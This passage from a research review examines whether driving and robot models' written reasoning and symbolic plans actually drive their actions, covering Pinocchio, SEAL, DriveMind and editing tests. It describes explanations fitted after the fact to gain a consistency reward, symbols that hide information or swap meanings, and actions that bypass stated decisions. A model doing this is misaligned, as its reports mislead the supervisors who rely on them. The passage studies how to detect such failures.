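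Handing over the decision also reduced average accuracy, from 59 to 50 per cent on claims, from 49 to 28 per cent on tables and from 40 to 30 per cent on code. A program that always follows the structure also follows any errors in it. Nguyen and colleagues described the same trade-off for driving models.

### When the symbols carry extra information

Even a planner that receives only the stated picture can mislead people who read that picture. The standard example of this design is the concept bottleneck model, introduced by Koh and colleagues in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It predicts concepts that a person can understand, such as signs of damage in a knee X-ray, then makes its final prediction from these concepts alone. A doctor can correct a concept and get a new prediction. But the concepts usually have numerical values, which can carry information that the concepts' names don't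 describe.

Suppose the household robot's graph gives a confidence for each edge, and its designers train the graph builder and the planner together to deliver cups without spilling. The graph has no edge for what a cup contains. During training, the builder learns to give on(cup, table) a confidence of 0.99 when the cup is empty and 0.91 when it is full, and the planner learns to move slowly at 0.91. A person reading the graph would take both numbers to mean "the cup is on the table". If a supervisor saw the cup on the table and raised the confidence from 0.91 to 1, the robot would speed up and spill the coffee.

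Everything the planner uses still passes through the graph, so the test from the cup example would not detect a bypass. Rounding the confidences would reveal the leak, because the robot would then carry full and empty cups at the same speed.

Agent-BRACE's seven labels could leak information in a similar way, since part of the belief model's reward comes from the policy's success. Other parts reward accurate beliefs, and there is no evidence of a leak, but the labels don't reliably mean what a reader would expect. Claims labelled "unknown" were true 68 per cent of the time in one set of measurements and 54 per cent in another. Singh and colleagues call the beliefs well calibrated because their Brier score, a measure of error in stated probabilities, fell from 0.40 to 0.28 over an episode. Giving every claim a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.25, which is better. The scoring may be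 part of the problem, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero.

### When the symbols mean something else

A system can also reach the right decisions with symbols whose labels are wrong. Marconato and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. One of their examples is a car with a fixed rule that it must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If training checks only whether the car stops, the car can learn to swap the two symbols:

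| On the road | Symbols the car writes | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | "red light" | Stop |
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | Stop |
| Both | "pedestrian" and "red light" | Stop |
| Neither | None | Go |

Every action is correct, and the rule uses only the symbols. The car would also pass an editing test, because deleting "red light" while a pedestrian is crossing would make it drive on. Only comparing the symbols with the road would reveal the swap.

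The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. Suppose the same system controls an ambulance that may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. The system approaches someone crossing the road, writes "red light" and keeps going.

Training on labelled pedestrians and lights would make this swap much less likely. MomaGraph-R1 has a similar safeguard, because its training rewards it for naming the right objects and relations, but that reward does not depend on whether the plan follows the graph.

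## Training and runtime checks that tie actions to the stated picture

Developers who let the planner keep the camera images can still try to make the text influence its actions. They can train the planner to act consistently with what it writes, or check each action against the text before carrying it out. The simplest approach is to train on examples that contain reasoning and hope the planner learns to use it.

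### Training with and without reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, investigated whether this works. They built a dataset called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments in recorded drives. Each example contains camera images, text about the car's speed, recent motion and route, written reasoning, and the path the driver took. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning. It received the driver's future path, along with instructions to write as though it were predicting that path. The researchers then trained separate copies of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of this material. The table gives results for three-second plans, with both scores out of 100:

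| Training material | Match with recorded drive | Displacement error | Score in simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 0.33 m | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 0.33 m | 92.60 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 0.32 m | 92.54 |
| No text about the car or route | 54.56 | 2.26 m | 79.19 |

Removing the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the images, made almost no difference. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not mediate the plan.

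The comparison can't show whether a model's text drives its path, because each row describes a different model. As Manalu and colleagues point out, nobody changed what a trained model had written and checked whether its path changed too. Agent B, the hypothetical driver, brakes mostly because of its text. A similar model that never learned to write and brakes because of the images might score equally well, yet changing B's text to "clear" would still usually make B drive on. DriveMind therefore tests whether training on reasoning improves planning, and finds that it doesn't for these short plans.

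Reasoning also could not help much on this task. A car's current speed and direction largely determine where it will be in three seconds, which is probably why a model without images did so well. Any planner would struggle without the text about the car's motion, since a still image doesn't show how fast the car is going.

A smaller test in the same paper provides better evidence of a bypass. The researchers kept the images the same but mirrored the car's recorded motion, so that a car that had merged from the left now appeared to have merged from the right. The trained model reversed its planned manoeuvre, but its reasoning often still supported the original direction. In those cases, the altered history must have reached the plan without passing through the stated decision. Song and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the text may still have had some influence.

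Their conclusion also doesn't hold for every driving model trained on reasoning. *GridDriver* (2026) reports that edits to a fixed model's explanation shifted its planned path. The effects were similar whether or not the model received explicit information about the car's motion. Wagner and colleagues found that Alpamayo 2, like Alpamayo-1.5, planned about as well without its text as with it. However, a model that doesn't need its text may still follow that text when the text is wrong.

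### Pinocchio and the reward for consistency

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but they rewarded only accurate paths and correctly formatted output, so the reward did not favour plans that followed the text. Foutter and colleagues compared 200 pairs of outputs from an Alpamayo model before and after reinforcement learning to see how it changed the model's reasoning. Sideways error fell most reliably when an annotator preferred the new reasoning. But driving could improve without better explanations, since the error also fell in cases where neither explanation fitted the scene and in cases where the annotator preferred the old one.

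They therefore trained their critic, Pinocchio, to supply a separate reward by checking the five links described earlier, from the camera image to the trajectory. Its 40,000 training examples included ordinary reasoning, the planner's own output, examples with one part swapped in from another drive, and examples with a planted contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent. In a sample of 100 examples, Gemini's labels matched the majority of four human annotators 87 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio, which is much smaller, reproduced Gemini's labels with 87 per cent balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to consistent and inconsistent cases.

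Pinocchio is supposed to check whether a model's justification follows from its scene description, but the labelling instructions told Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description. A justification that contradicted the description could therefore pass if it matched the image.

During reinforcement learning, the planner received the reward

r = −(displacement error in metres) + Σ log P(link is consistent) + format reward

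where the sum covers the five links and P is Pinocchio's estimate. If P is 0.9 for every link, the sum is about −0.53. If one link falls to 0.05, the sum is about −3.42. One clear contradiction then costs as much as 2.9 metres of extra displacement error, so the planner can't easily compensate for it by doing well on the other four.

The main test used about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, whereas the training scenes came from the United States:

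| What the training rewarded | Displacement error | All links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to a reference answer | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate trajectories and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues describe these results as gains of 4 and 18 per cent in faithfulness, but the figures are differences in percentage points between the last row and the two above it. Gemini labelled Pinocchio's training data and also judged the final outputs, so some of the gain may reflect a closer fit to Gemini's preferences. In the second row, consistency rose by almost 16 points when the reward covered only the trajectory, perhaps because better trajectories more often matched what was already in the text.

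The researchers also tested the planner on rare hazards, using Gemini to add a fire, an oncoming vehicle, a fallen cyclist or a similar danger to 66 scenes. For full credit, the text had to identify the hazard, the trajectory had to respond sensibly, and the two had to be consistent. The planner trained with Pinocchio achieved this in 7.6 per cent of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of about two scenes.

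The separate scores suggest that the new planner could still choose a trajectory without relying on its text. Its trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes, but its text identified the hazard and stated a sensible response in only 12, so at least nine of the proper responses lacked an adequate explanation. Some of those texts may have mentioned the hazard vaguely, but the planner probably got much of what it needed from the images.

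### Choosing an action that fits the plan

Developers can also leave the model as it is and check its actions at run time. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, did this with a simulated robot that writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" before it moves. Their method, SEAL, has three steps:

1. Keep the written plan fixed and sample several action sequences from the robot's model, usually ten.
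2. Simulate the outcome of each sequence.
3. Show GPT-4o the plan, an image from the start of the task and an image of the predicted outcome, and carry out the first sequence that it judges to have fulfilled the plan.

The robot's plans were usually right, and most failures came from its movements. For example, it might write that it would pick up the soup but grasp the cream cheese instead. SEAL raised success rates to between 94 and 97 per cent on familiar tasks, and improved on other methods by up to 15 per cent on new combinations of familiar skills. When the researchers changed the camera viewpoint and background, SEAL succeeded 45 per cent of the time, still the best of the four methods compared.

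Selecting among sampled actions can make the robot's behaviour depend on its plan even if the plan has no effect on the underlying model's proposals. Suppose the model reaches for the soup in 60 per cent of samples and the butter in 40 per cent, whatever plan it has written. Ten samples will include at least one attempt at the butter 99.4 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰), so with a perfect checker, changing the plan from "soup" to "butter" would almost always change what the robot picks up. But if only 1 per cent of samples reach for the butter, the chance that ten samples include such an attempt is less than 10 per cent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't select an action the model never proposes.

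Running copies of the simulator also gave the experiments an unusually good way to predict outcomes. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, and errors in that model could make a bad action look suitable. GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged the outcomes, especially when objects blocked the view or the exact grip mattered.

SEAL ties actions to the plan more than to the robot's picture of its situation. Before each plan, the robot also lists what it has already done. If it wrongly writes that the soup is in the basket, its next plan may be to pick up the butter, and the checker would approve a sequence that picks up the butter. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) ties actions to the picture itself. A vision-language model writes a sheet of facts about the road, which the system uses as explicit constraints on a driving planner that proposes and scores possible paths. Each fact's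 effect can therefore be traced, but the facts improved driving only in some situations.

### A fixed vocabulary for driving decisions

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, limits the model to writing two to six labels from a fixed vocabulary instead of sentences. The labels have meanings such as "prepare to turn right", "slow down" and "yield to a hazard". The model then plans a six-second trajectory. The output has to be short because the system must plan twelve times a second, which leaves 83 milliseconds for each plan. XPeng's researchers estimate that the labels take at most 66 milliseconds, compared with up to 307 for ordinary written reasoning.

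On lane changes, the average sideways error was 0.59 metres for a model trained without reasoning, 0.36 for one trained with reasoning in ordinary sentences and 0.31 for one trained with the labels. On general driving, the sentences increased the error slightly, while the labels reduced it from 0.26 to 0.22 metres. The models were trained separately, so this comparison has the same limitation as DriveMind's.

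The training procedure should encourage the planner to use the labels. The researchers derived each label from the path the driver actually took, then gave the planner the correct labels during training, so "change to the left lane" provided information about the future that the images might not. But the planner can still use the images directly, and the paper reports no test in which anyone changed a label.

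Such a test would be easier than editing prose, because a researcher could replace "change left" with "change right" without altering sentence structure or length. The vocabulary also has separate labels for changing left to follow the route and changing left to drive more efficiently. Swapping these labels would change the reason but keep the manoeuvre the same. If the car then moved over earlier or later in a way that suited the new reason, the stated reason would be affecting the plan.

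### More cautious but not more discerning

Another approach is to train the model to reason about what caused a danger. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, studied counterfactual reasoning, which here means reasoning about whether an accident would still have happened without a particular cause. They trained two versions of each of five vision-language models on accident videos, one with this reasoning and one without. The models had to decide whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed.

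Counterfactual reasoning generally made the models more cautious. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on "stop" cases from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on "keep speed" cases from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent. The shift remained after reinforcement learning. In ordinary videos with no accident, versions of this model with counterfactual reasoning chose to stop or slow down 61 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 25 per cent for versions without it.

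Oh and Lee hid different parts of driving videos to test whether decisions depended on the cause of the danger. People changed their decisions mostly when the object that caused the accident was hidden. Qwen2.5-VL-3B with counterfactual reasoning changed its decision in 52 per cent of cases when that object was hidden, 55 per cent when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52 per cent when part of the background was hidden. Without the reasoning, all three figures were about 46 per cent, so the reasoning made the model's decisions less stable without making them depend more on the cause of the accident.

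Oh and Lee argue that the reasoning acts as a linguistic shortcut. Their results leave open whether the written text causes the caution at run time or whether training on it changed the model more generally. The order of the output favours the second explanation. The models state whether an accident has occurred before they write any counterfactual reasoning, so the written reasoning cannot have changed that statement. The statement still shifted with counterfactual training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly recognised the absence of an accident in 49.4 per cent of cases without the training and 32.6 per cent with it.

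Extra caution can also look like better driving in a benchmark. Oh and Lee trained models on another driving dataset and counted how often the planned path moved at least 0.3 metres sideways. Counterfactual training reduced the share of scenes with such a move from 8.9 to 3.1 per cent, and from 17.9 to 6.0 per cent in scenes where the human driver had made one. Most recorded drives in the dataset are nearly straight, so a model that rarely turns can still have a low average error.

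### Fitting the statement to the action

Rewarding agreement between text and action has a basic weakness. The model can earn the reward by changing the action to follow the text, or by changing the text to describe what it was going to do anyway. Here is an invented example of a model that initially ignores its text:

| | Text and action agree | Action follows a swapped text |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0% |
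| After the planner learns to follow the text | 100% | 100% |
| After the model learns to describe its plan | 100% | 0% |

A perfect consistency judge would give the two trained models the same score, even if both write their text before acting.

Pinocchio's reward may even favour changing the text over changing the trajectory. Changing a good trajectory to fit a mistaken sentence raises the displacement error. The model can instead change the sentence to fit the trajectory, which leaves the error the same and raises the consistency reward as long as the new sentence also fits the scene.

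Research outside driving suggests that this is a practical concern. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compared ways of training models to judge whether images would persuade people. The most consistent model had learned from explanations that another model wrote after receiving the correct answer. Training raised its consistency by about 9 percentage points. This shows that training on explanations fitted to known answers can produce a high consistency score, but not whether the model's answers came to depend more on its explanations.

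Rewarding consistency can also lead to other shortcuts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes training in which models earned credit only if their answer was correct and their reasoning supported it. The models stayed consistent, but they settled on easy strategies, such as following a correct caption in the prompt, and did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning. The model that judges consistency may also be unreliable. *CORA* (2026) uses a small model to reward agreement between reasoning and answers, while *CLARity* (2025) warns that small judges can miss contradictions and that somewhat larger ones can accept shortcuts that only look plausible.

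Some designs make it harder to fit the statement to the action. SEAL fixes the plan before it compares actions. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) uses a similar idea in training by sampling several actions for the same piece of reasoning and rewarding those that match it. Because the reasoning stays the same, only a change in the action can earn a higher reward.

### What to measure after training

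To find out whether training changed how the model acts or only how it describes its plan, researchers could run the editing tests before and after training, with the same swapped texts and paraphrases, and compare the net effects. If training made the action depend more on the text, the net effect should grow and the car should do what the new text describes. If the model only learned to describe its plan better, agreement would rise but the net effect would stay about the same. A clean test needs two versions that differ only in the consistency reward, and Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 differ in other ways too.

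Another test would give the trained model the text it wrote for the same scenes before it was trained. If its actions matched this old text much better than before training, the planner must have changed. If agreement fell back to its original level, the improvement came from the new text.

Foutter and colleagues already have most of what they would need for such tests. They rewarded one of their comparison models when its trajectory was more probable after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. Although this directly rewards a form of dependence, the model's consistency score was 43.9 per cent, almost the same as the 43.4 per cent for training on trajectories alone. The score may have missed an increase in dependence, since text can influence a trajectory without making the two agree. Applying the same probability comparison to all the trained planners would help to show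 whether dependence increased.

That calculation shows only whether the original trajectory becomes less probable after the text changes, so researchers should also check that the new trajectory follows the new text, as in other editing tests.

They should also edit the description separately, before the model writes its decision, because a consistency reward might train the planner to act on a decision like "slow down" while it still doesn't respond to a description like "a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk".

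Probes could help explain a negative result. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) points out that earlier work on stated reasoning and learned critics does not distinguish whether a model has detected a hazard from whether the hazard controls its trajectory. If a probe can read a pedestrian from the activations, but changing either the text or the activations for "pedestrian" does not affect braking, more training on descriptions is unlikely to help. Developers would need to work on the connection between what the model detects and how it plans.
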